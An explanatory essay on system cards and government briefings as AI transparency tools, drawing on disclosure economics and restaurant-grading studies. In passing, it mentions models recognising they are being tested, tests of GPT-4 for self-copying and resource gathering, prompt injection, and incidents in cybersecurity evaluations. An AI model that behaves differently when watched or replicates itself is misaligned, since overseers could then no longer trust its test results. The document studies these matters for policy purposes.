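# System cards and government briefings as transparency tools for frontier AI

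## What system cards and government briefings are

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes with a new model. In it, the company describes what the model can do, how it tested the model for danger, what safeguards it added, and how much risk it believes remains. In a government briefing, the company privately tells officials what a model can do or has done, either before a release or after an incident. Both matter mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because outsiders have few other ways to learn what such a model can do before its public release.

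Companies took up both practices without any law requiring it. The promises that leading developers made to the US government in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024 were also voluntary. Some US states and the European Union have only recently made parts of this disclosure required by law, with penalties for not complying.

### From two pages to three hundred

The system card grew out of the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should attach a record of one or two pages describing it. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, which is why people usually date the model card to that year. They were worried about bias. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect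 her face, and such errors tended to surface only after a product in use had harmed someone. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish test results for each group and for combinations of groups, since error rates that look tolerable for women and for darker-skinned people separately can hide a much higher one for darker-skinned women.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper includes completed cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that flags toxic comments.

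Model cards left companies considerable discretion over what to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a developer might be unable to publish details of its training data, and they did not want to force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. They relied on self-interest for enforcement, reasoning that developers would have a reason to supply cards because buyers could compare them and choose better. The paper mentions regulators only as readers of the cards.

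The template also had no obvious place for the safety evaluations and risk assessments that fill today's cards. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for standard reporting of test results, notes that the template has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for either. The omission was reasonable because the template was designed around smile detectors, which cannot help anyone build a weapon.

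Documentation expanded from models to systems in February 2022, when Meta published what it called its inaugural system card, on the software that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argues that a model rarely acts alone. The same image classifier might serve one system that flags harmful posts and another that recommends posts a user may like, and a reader would learn little about either from a card on the classifier. Meta hoped that ordinary users as well as experts would read the system card. It also noted that a system keeps changing after its card is published and that too much detail can help an attacker. System cards still face both difficulties.

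OpenAI wrote a system card the same year for the preview of DALL·E 2, an image generator. The preview began in April for a limited number of trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI's later *DALL·E 3 System Card* cites model cards and system cards as its inspiration.

The system card took on roughly its present role with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI (2023) included the card in the model's technical report, and according to *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the card was 60 pages long. OpenAI examined risks ranging from false statements and hate speech to cyberattacks and the spread of weapons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and that month the company began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe it for weaknesses. Much of the card compares an early version that had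 few safeguards with the version that went on sale, so readers can see what the model could do and what the safeguards removed. OpenAI also arranged for an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so.

OpenAI was fairly open about the card's gaps. It called the card "not comprehensive", described its examples as cherry-picked, and excluded custom fine-tuning (further training for a customer's own purposes) and the model's handling of images.

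Cards have since grown longer. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release, goes up to page 245. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months later, was 319 pages long, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI's cards are far shorter, and Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* calls the one for that model "stingy" by comparison. Anthropic has continued the practice, publishing a system card when it introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026.

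A large card today usually opens with a summary and a description of the training data, then explains how the company decided to release the model. Tests for dangerous capabilities follow, typically with separate parts on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and cyberattack. An alignment assessment covers whether the model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. It may also cover evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make test results a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Other parts cover safeguards (how often the model refuses harmful requests and harmless ones), political and social bias, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. The company also reports scores on standard benchmarks and summarises what outside testers found. A verdict on overall risk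 appears near the front. In its card of 1 September 2026 for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

The length of a system card is a bad measure of what a reader learns about danger. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic devoted about ninety pages to alignment and nearly forty to the model's possible welfare. It devoted seven to cyberattacks, the main reason for withholding the model, and gave more detail in a separate technical post. Cards can also change after publication. Anthropic corrected this one the next day, partly to remove a quotation that had come from a different model.

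### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

A dangerous capability is an ability that could help someone cause severe harm. Most AI companies worry about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research, which could speed up the arrival of the other capabilities. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Mythos Preview found previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human guidance. The same ability can help a software company repair its products or a criminal break into them.

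A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Under its policy, Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports on its models. When it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. It often does this in the system card. Much of a card is structured as it is because the company is answering questions that it set for itself in its framework.

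A capability threshold is the level of capability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it has the relevant capabilities for making existing weapons, and CB-2 if it has them for making new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as past CB-1 but short of CB-2, and released it with expanded safeguards on biological topics. For automated AI research, the threshold is whether Anthropic's models have compressed two years of progress into one.

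Applying any of these thresholds takes judgment. Anthropic wrote its own thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided whether the model had crossed them, and that decision can be close. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the research threshold, but held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". A company can also act when no threshold requires it to. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its decision to hold Mythos Preview back did not stem from the requirements of its own policy.

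### Briefing, access, reporting and notice

Two government bodies do most of the official testing discussed in this field. One is the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and dropped "Safety" from its name in June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* describes. In autumn 2026 it took the name that its parent agency, NIST, now uses on its website, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

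The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests frontier models and publishes findings, but it has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a company to change or delay a release. According to figures in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), it has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gets $10 million a year.

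Suppose a company's newest model can break into a hospital's computer network. If the company announces that it has "worked with the government" on the model, that could mean several things.

A company might brief the government by asking to meet national-security officials and telling them what it knows about a model. The company chooses what to tell them and when. The officials can ask questions but have no independent way to check the answers. The public may hear that a briefing took place, as it did with Mythos Preview, but does not learn what was said unless someone publishes or leaks it.

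A company can also give government staff access to the model so that they can test it themselves. They may find something the company missed. Testing before release is called pre-deployment testing, a term that also covers tests by the company itself and by private outsiders such as the Alignment Research Center. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said it had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other parts of government may take part. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. This is sensible, because if a model refuses every request for help with an attack, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got round the refusals.

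What the public learns from access depends on who is willing to publish. UK AISI issues findings under its own name. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that UK AISI's American counterpart used to publish reports but has stopped. Sometimes the company's card gives a partial view. Anthropic disclosed that government organisations were among the outside groups that tested Mythos Preview, and that it had considered the results in its own risk assessment. In such cases, readers get the government's findings second-hand from the company, which has the most interest in how they sound.

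Reporting means filing a document that a rule requires. The rule sets what the document must contain and when it is due, so officials can expect comparable information from every developer it covers, including those that would rather disclose nothing. Some laws require the filing to be published, while others let the authority keep it confidential, and companies can usually redact trade secrets. A system card that a company publishes voluntarily is not a filing in this sense, although the same text can serve as both.

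Finally, suppose the model does break into a hospital, during a test that went wrong or in the hands of a criminal. Incident notice means telling the authorities that this has happened. It concerns an event rather than an ability, and it quickly becomes less useful if delayed, since the hospital may need help that night. The public may find out later from the company or the government, sooner from the victim, or never. American practice is unsettled. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that President Trump set up in October 2026, has 120 days to make recommendations on AI policy, and its tasks include reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.

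Testing access, incident reporting, briefings and filings are not substitutes for one another, though they are easily confused. A government may test a model thoroughly and still not hear about later incidents, because an agreement to provide access need not include a promise to report them. Officials may receive a frank briefing without having a chance to test any of its claims. A complete set of filings is of little use to an agency without the staff to read them.

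Mitchell and colleagues expected people to read model cards, compare them and choose differently, and developers to respond. Private briefings similarly depend on officials acting on what they hear. It is far from obvious that either expectation holds for frontier models, where buyers face 300 pages and officials may have no power to act. Evidence is needed on whether disclosure changes what companies, governments or users do, and whether it does so only when the law compels it.

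## Why disclosure should work, and when it should fail

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately argued that sellers will reveal bad news about their own products even if no law requires it. This argument, known as the unravelling result, is the best theoretical reason to expect voluntary system cards to be useful, but it rests on assumptions that often don't hold for frontier AI.

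### Why silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or say something vague, but may not lie. If the seller keeps quiet, a sensible buyer assumes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six. So every seller does best by giving the full count, and only a seller with an empty box gains nothing by speaking. Grossman thought it remarkable that this holds even for a monopolist, who faces no pressure from honest rivals.

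In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer does best to adopt what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever the salesman leaves out is unfavourable. Milgrom pointed out that the model also fits a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator.

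The argument applies to AI if we put a number on danger. Suppose that companies' newest models range evenly in risk from 0 to 100, and that only the company itself knows its model's figure. Customers, investors and officials treat a company worse the more dangerous they think its model is, so suppose its loss equals the risk they assume. If every company stays silent, they assume the average, 50, and any company below 50 gains by publishing. Once those companies have published, the silent ones all lie between 50 and 100, so the estimate for them rises to 75. Companies between 50 and 75 then publish too, which raises the estimate to 87.5. The next round raises it to 93.75, so even a company at 90 does better by publishing. This continues until only the company at 100 has no reason to publish.

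Grossman concluded that if disclosure is free, the wish to inform buyers does not justify a law requiring it, because a law against lying is enough. But he told readers to view this conclusion "with extreme caution", because it fails once disclosure costs something.

### What a small cost does

Suppose now that publishing adds 10 to a company's loss, whatever it reveals. A company at risk *r* that publishes loses *r* + 10. If it stays silent and is the safest company to do so, the audience assumes its risk is the average of those from *r* to 100, so it loses (*r* + 100)/2. It publishes when *r* + 10 is less than (*r* + 100)/2, which means when *r* is below 80.

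So the companies above 80 stay silent, and the audience assumes a risk of 90 for all of them. A company at 75 still publishes, because it loses 85 by publishing and would lose 90 by staying silent. A company at 85 stays silent, because it would lose 95 by publishing. A modest cost therefore keeps the riskiest fifth silent, and these are the companies the public most needs to hear from. With a cost of *c* the cut-off is 100 − 2*c*, so each extra point of cost lowers the cut-off by two points, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces the general result to work by Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983.

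For an AI company, disclosure takes staff time, can reveal trade secrets and creates legal exposure. An attacker could also use something in the system card to cause harm. That risk is probably greater for more dangerous models, since a detailed account of a weak model's hacking skills helps nobody. If so, more companies will stay silent than we would expect if the drawbacks of disclosure were the same for every model.

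A private briefing harms a company less than a system card does, because rivals and attackers do not see the information. If the harm were 3 for a briefing and 10 for a card, only companies above 94 would keep quiet. This favours briefings, but only if officials notice when a company is silent. A missing system card is easy to notice once a model is on sale, but officials may not know that an unreleased model exists, in which case they cannot conclude anything from the lack of a briefing.

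### When nobody knows whether the company looked

Unravelling also assumes that the audience knows the company has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without hurting the business. One explanation is that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast. In *With a Grain of Salt* (2023), which builds on this set-up, a manager who knows nothing cannot prove it and has to remain silent, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed. Investors still mark down a silent firm, but *The Kind of Silence* (2022) describes the discount as an average over two possibilities, that the managers have no news or that they are hiding some.

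Suppose disclosure in the example is free again, but one company in four has not tested its model and the audience cannot tell which. Tested companies now stay silent if their model's risk is above about 67, which means a third of them conceal their results. Half of the silent companies are then untested, with an average risk of 50, and the other half are hiding results that average about 83. The audience therefore assumes a risk of about 67 for every silent company, including one that knows its model is at 95.

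Google created roughly this situation in 2025 when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests. In the meantime, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, it was unclear whether Google had tested the model for safety at all. Outsiders could not tell whether the results were bad, did not exist, or were just slow to be published. A published card raises the same doubt when it reports no test for some ability, because the company may have skipped the test or left out a result it disliked.

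One remedy is to make companies say which tests they skipped. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties group, argued in its response to a draft report on AI policy in California that developers would be more reluctant to skip a critical test if they had to admit it publicly. In Dye's model, a company with bad news could then no longer stay silent and be mistaken for one that hadn't run the test.

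A rule that only forces companies to publish the results they have is riskier. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warned in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that such a duty may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and the example shows why. When companies are free to hide bad results, a company that tests, publishes results below 67 and hides those above it ends up with an assumed risk of 44 on average, against 67 for a company that never tested. If the law makes every tested company publish, testing yields an average of 50. Untested companies also get 50, because they can now be recognised as untested. Testing then no longer lowers a company's assumed risk on average, so any expense of testing becomes a reason not to do it. Companies do have other reasons to test, such as finding faults they can fix, so the effect may be small in practice. Still, a duty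 to publish results works better when companies are also required to test.

In a briefing, officials can ask whether the company ran a particular test, but only if they know enough to ask. Grossman conceded in a footnote that disclosure laws seem to help when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", and gave the example of a house with countless possible defects. Officials being briefed on a new kind of model are probably more like the house buyer than someone who wants to know how many apples are in a box.

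### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman and Milgrom both ruled out lying because someone could check the claims. Grossman counted a jeweller's statement of a diamond's weight as checkable, because anyone can weigh the stone, but not a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody has settled what "best" means.

Some claims in system cards are easier to verify than others. Outsiders with access to the model can check a score on a public benchmark by rerunning the test, but they would find it much harder to check a verdict that the overall risk of catastrophe is "low."

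Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and impossible to verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed sender who talks to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. They showed that the sender will report only which of a few ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose that officials set their precautions equal to the risk they believe in. The company also wants to avoid a disaster, but it always prefers precautions 10 points lower than the officials would choose. If officials took exact figures at face value, the company would understate the risk by 10 points, and officials would soon stop believing the figures. Two words can still be informative. The company says "low" for any risk below 70 and "high" for any risk above it, and officials respond with precautions of 35 and 85. A company whose risk is exactly 70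 would like precautions of 60, halfway between the two, so it has nothing to gain from using the wrong word. If the gap between the two sides shrinks to 5 points, the company can credibly distinguish three ranges. At 25 points or more, the words carry no information. This fits the general finding of Crawford and Sobel that talk can be more informative when the two sides want similar things.

System cards do give their verdicts in a few coarse grades, but the reason may be that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe precisely, rather than strategy. CDT thought that grades such as "low" and "medium" have limited value on their own, because the science of testing models is so young that outsiders cannot assume a company's tests are sound, even if it ran them in good faith. It wanted companies to publish enough scientific detail for independent experts to repeat the work. Transformer quotes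 an analyst who could not tell, from the multiple-choice tests OpenAI used, whether its o1-preview model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and who added, "And I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." If OpenAI cannot tell, more honesty would not help, because the company does not have the information its audience wants.

A briefing is usually closer to cheap talk than a card is, since no academic or rival will read it and object. How much officials can learn from it then depends on whether they and the company want the same thing on the subject at hand. A company and a security agency both want to keep foreign hackers from using a model against the power grid, so they can probably talk frankly about that. They may want very different things when the question is whether to delay a profitable release, and officials should discount what the company says about it.

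Most real communication mixes the two kinds of claim. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, modelled a sender who can combine cheap talk with messages that are costly to misreport. An AI company does something similar when it briefs officials and also lets them test the model, because the test results limit what the company can plausibly say in the briefing.

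Grossman proposed warranties as another way to deal with claims that buyers cannot verify. A lawyer who cannot prove her skill can offer to charge $10,000 if she wins and only $1,000 if she loses. A seller who refuses to offer full cover reveals that his product is worse than he claims. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a company that accepts liability for the harm its model causes. This would be informative only up to a point, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what the company can pay, and a warranty protects the buyer, while the victims of a cyberattack are usually other people.

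### Audiences that cannot respond

In all of these models, the company cares what the audience believes because the audience will act on those beliefs. Milgrom noticed another possible outcome in his sales game, in which the buyer decides to ignore the salesman, who then has no reason to say anything useful. He set this outcome aside as unreasonable because a real buyer would not ignore precise information relevant to a purchase.

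A company gains little beyond goodwill by being candid rather than vague with an official who has no power to delay a release, because the official has no decision that the information could affect. UK AISI's staff can understand a frank briefing very well, but they cannot delay a release either.

Customers have to decide whether to buy a frontier model, but its danger falls mostly on people who never bought it, whereas the person who buys the apples also eats them. A customer may even want the dangerous ability. If a model is found to be able to break into well-defended software, a hospital would see a warning, while a software company looking for its own bugs would see a reason to buy. Unravelling then pushes companies to disclose their models' strengths, because a company that publishes no impressive scores will look as though it has a weak model. Customers put much less pressure on a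 company to reveal that its safeguards are weak.

Readers also have limited attention. Milgrom worked out a version of his game in which the buyer can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst of those. A company that publishes 300 pages has not formally left anything out, but most readers will see only the summary and the headline scores, which the company chooses.

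Making disclosure compulsory may not fix this. Grossman gave the example of securities law, which requires issuers of new shares to disclose every material fact. Buyers who lose money can sue over anything left out, so issuers disclose an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant. Readers then struggle to interpret the disclosures, which may end up too noisy to reveal the seller's quality.

### Four views of what to do

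People who accept most of this theory still disagree about policy. The disagreement is largely about which of the assumptions matters most.

One camp wants disclosure first and other rules later, if at all. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers should have to publish a safety framework and a system card, with redactions for sensitive material, and that lying about compliance with the framework should be illegal. It suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. It proposed no rigid standards for the models, because evaluation methods go out of date within months and people still disagree about whether and when catastrophic risks will arrive. Disclosure would give policymakers evidence to decide whether more rules are needed, and a legal duty to disclose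 would prevent companies from stopping publication as their models became more powerful.

CDT was responding to a California working group's draft report from March 2025, which took a similar position. The report paired disclosure with outside assessment, legal protection for independent researchers and reports of adverse events, in the spirit of "trust but verify". CDT praised this as "evidence-seeking" policy, on the grounds that governments will wait too long if they don't ask for good evidence.

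This is a strong case, and the ban on false statements provides part of what Grossman's argument requires. But the case assumes that society can recover from its mistakes as it learns. An August 2026 column in Semafor compared AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and scientific progress to become safe. The columnist acknowledged that anyone who believes humanity could lose control of AI will reject the comparison, since losing control would leave no second chance. Anthropic also already published both kinds of document, so the duty it proposed would have been a lighter burden for it than for a more secretive rival.

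The argument for confidential sharing is that defenders and attackers often want the same details. A hospital's security team and a criminal would both like to know exactly how a model got into a similar network. Officials can receive this information, warn the hospital and keep the method secret. A Semafor columnist made this argument in defence of a White House review framework whose details the government did not plan to release. Early knowledge of a model's offensive cyber abilities gives the government a head start, and he thought that knowledge should be private anyway. He also acknowledged that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, and that secrecy does little for public confidence.

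*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) makes the security argument for secrecy look weaker than it used to. It argues that as AI drives the cost of searching for software flaws towards zero, attackers will find the flaws whether or not anyone discloses them. Defenders' only remaining head start comes from having the newest model while attackers are a generation behind. If that is right, giving defenders early access does more good than keeping quiet. Secrecy still makes sense for a working method of attack until the software's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but much less for a company's reasons for deciding that a model was safe to release, which are of little use to attackers.

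Supporters of binding rules worry that companies will break voluntary promises of transparency as their models become more capable. CDT gave two reasons to expect this. Better models earn more money, so a delay caused by transparency requirements costs more. Better models are also more likely to have hazardous abilities, and companies may see disclosing them as a risk to their reputation. In the worked example, this means that the cost of disclosure rises with the danger and the silent group expands at the top, so voluntary disclosure is weakest when the news is worst. I find no good answer to this problem in the theory of voluntary disclosure.

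 A penalty for silence changes the sum, provided that it costs the company more than the bad news would.

Sceptics doubt that the documents do much beyond making companies look responsible. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded a think tank on AI policy, told Transformer that AI companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework". CDT, though it favours transparency, warned of "transparency-washing", in which companies make easy, token disclosures that create no real accountability. Token measures can also do harm by using up the limited time politicians have for AI.

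Some system cards contain admissions no advertiser would choose, such as Anthropic's statement that it had less confidence than ever before in one of its conclusions about a threshold. A sceptic can answer that candour improves a company's image and carries little risk if it has no consequences. A better test is whether a company ever publishes something that loses it a sale or delays a release.

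### Different information for different recipients

Developers have options between telling everyone and telling a few officials. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, designed a reporting scheme that sends different information to different recipients. Only governments would learn how a company built its model, including its training data, computing resources and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. Developers could restrict the most dangerous details to particular parts of government.

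Several features of the scheme make disclosure more attractive to companies. Rivals would not see a company's trade secrets, and the reports they receive could omit its name, although they might guess it from the tests. Only developers that contribute information would receive any. Companies could also pay a bond when they join and gradually get it back for taking part in good faith, which is a little like one of Grossman's warranties.

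If participation were voluntary, the scheme would probably still miss the companies that matter most, because access to other developers' safety findings appeals mainly to companies that care about safety. Kolt and colleagues also considered a compulsory version, with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and some protection from legal liability for what companies reveal.

Disclosure needs a competent recipient. Kolt and colleagues wanted government recipients to have secure systems, technical skill, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond, and they admitted that governments would have to build much of this capacity. The first American recipient they named was the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

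## What experiments on disclosure have found

A search of research preprints found no controlled study of whether system cards change what users, buyers, officials or developers do. The best available evidence comes from studies of much shorter documents about ordinary AI models and from studies of disclosure in other fields, especially restaurant hygiene.

### Model cards and downloads

Several small studies have looked at how people read or write such documents. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), participants understood a model's behaviour better when the card let them explore it, for example by adding their own data. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested short summaries of an AI system's risks and benefits with developers, compliance experts and members of the public, some of whom found the summaries too simple to be much help. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022)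 studied developers writing documentation. Those who had only a template mostly made small edits to it, and none of them discussed ethics, while those with a prompting tool thought more broadly about what to document. These findings concern understanding and drafting, so they don't show whether readers act on what they read.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, came closer to measuring behaviour with a study of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43 percent) had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of all downloads. This doesn't show that cards attract users, because the developer of a popular model has more reason to write one.

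In one trial, a researcher employed by Hugging Face wrote model cards of about 600 words each for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The research team then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as controls. For one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.6 to 47.5 percent, while downloads of the controls did not change significantly. For the other 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, against 2.4 percent for the controls.

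Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart, and the follow-up periods for both batches and the controls included the holiday. With so few models, the 29 percent may be partly due to chance.

The trial measured whether people downloaded a model, not whether they chose a safer one or used it more carefully, so even a solid result would be little evidence about danger. For a model with a dangerous capability, a card that increases downloads might do harm. The cards were also about two pages of practical documentation, written by someone at the platform rather than by the model's developer. They were closer to the 2019 proposal than to a modern system card.

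### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without making them show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens, and a month later the county voted to put grades in restaurant windows. From January 1998 inspectors issued an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card with its numerical score.

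*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection results, sales-tax records and hospital admissions to measure the effects of posting restaurant hygiene grades. Compulsory posting raised inspection scores by an average of 4.4 points, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Once posting was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and by about 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped by 20 percent.

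The last figure made the study famous. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the earlier study appeared, and that people cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the adoption debates the researchers identified. Scholars treated the earlier study as the model case of successful disclosure.

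The finding that restaurant grades reduced foodborne illness in Los Angeles has not held up well. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999, which is valid only if illness would have followed the same trend in both places without the grades. Ho and colleagues gathered hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and found that it would not have. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California, peaking around 1994, while Northern California largely escaped. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore already falling from an unusually high level when the grades were introduced. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, reported salmonella cases fell by 41 percent in 1998, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles.

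Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found the same apparent benefit, even though none of those counties had changed its policy. Part of the problem was that the original model assumed food-related illnesses and other digestive disorders followed a single trend outside Los Angeles. In fact, food-related illnesses were falling and the other disorders were rising. With Southern California as the comparison, dropping that assumption shrinks the estimated effect from a fall of about a quarter to roughly zero.

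In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) pointed out that admissions in Los Angeles still fell relative to central and northern California. They conceded that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this implausible because San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Any benefit should also have appeared first in Los Angeles and then spread gradually, because inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. Instead, the apparent effect showed up across the whole region at once.

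The critics make the stronger case, but they did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. It still appears that diners noticed the grades and that restaurants had a financial reason to earn good ones.

It is less certain that kitchens got cleaner. After the grades came in, scores bunched sharply at 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie thought this was most likely because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Their main evidence that hygiene had also improved was the fall in illness, a finding that has not held up. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but leniency could explain some of that rise.

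### When posting was optional

A closer parallel to voluntary system cards comes from Los Angeles County, where some restaurants could briefly choose whether to show their grades. Cities within the county adopted the posting rule at different times, and until a city did so, its restaurants received a grade card but did not have to post it. Scores in these cities rose by 3.25 points while posting was voluntary, nearly as much as when it was mandatory. Jin and Leslie warned against reading much into this, since many owners probably expected posting to become mandatory soon.

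Where posting was optional, however, revenue rose 3.3 percent at restaurants with an A, which was not significantly different from the change at restaurants with a B, a C or no card in the window. Jin and Leslie suspected that press coverage had left diners believing that posting was compulsory everywhere. Diners would then have assumed that a restaurant without a card hadn't been inspected yet, not that it was hiding a bad grade, so, as in Dye's model, a restaurant with a B could hide it without losing much revenue.

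Maricopa County, Arizona, adopted voluntary grades for restaurant inspections in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a grade being posted online. This was low for a setting that seemed ideal for the unravelling argument, since an official inspector had already produced the result and posting it was simple. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, as expected, but the best restaurants also posted less than those that had only just earned an A. The paper's preferred explanation is that a restaurant with an excellent reputation can show confidence by not posting, while one near the A cutoff needs the grade to stand out.

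If AI companies behave similarly, a missing or thin system card is hard to interpret. The company may have something to hide, or it may think its reputation is enough. An audience that always or never assumed the worst would misjudge some companies.

### Water suppliers, surgeons and advisers

Drinking water is a more encouraging case. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied suppliers in Massachusetts after federal law required them to give customers annual reports on water quality. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports to every customer, then violated drinking-water standards less often. Their customers could not easily switch suppliers, so lost sales are unlikely to explain the improvement. Complaints, embarrassment or attention from local politicians are more plausible explanations.

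Other disclosure schemes have had smaller effects. Ho and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which report cards on nursing homes made patients only minimally more likely to choose better-rated homes. They also cite research finding that grades given to schools affected local house prices for a while, but that the effect faded because the grades fluctuated so much. Jin and Leslie mention a 1998 study in which a free service that told parents about the quality and prices of child care made no difference to the quality of care.

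Report cards can also make things worse. A surgeon can lower their published death rate by operating better or by operating on healthier people. Dranove and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, examined the publication of death rates for heart surgery. They found that providers changed which patients they treated, and concluded that the report cards left society worse off. An AI company can similarly get a reassuring result without falsifying anything, by choosing easier tests or by putting less effort into drawing out what its model can do. Officials can reduce that opportunity by choosing and running their own tests, but not by only receiving a briefing.

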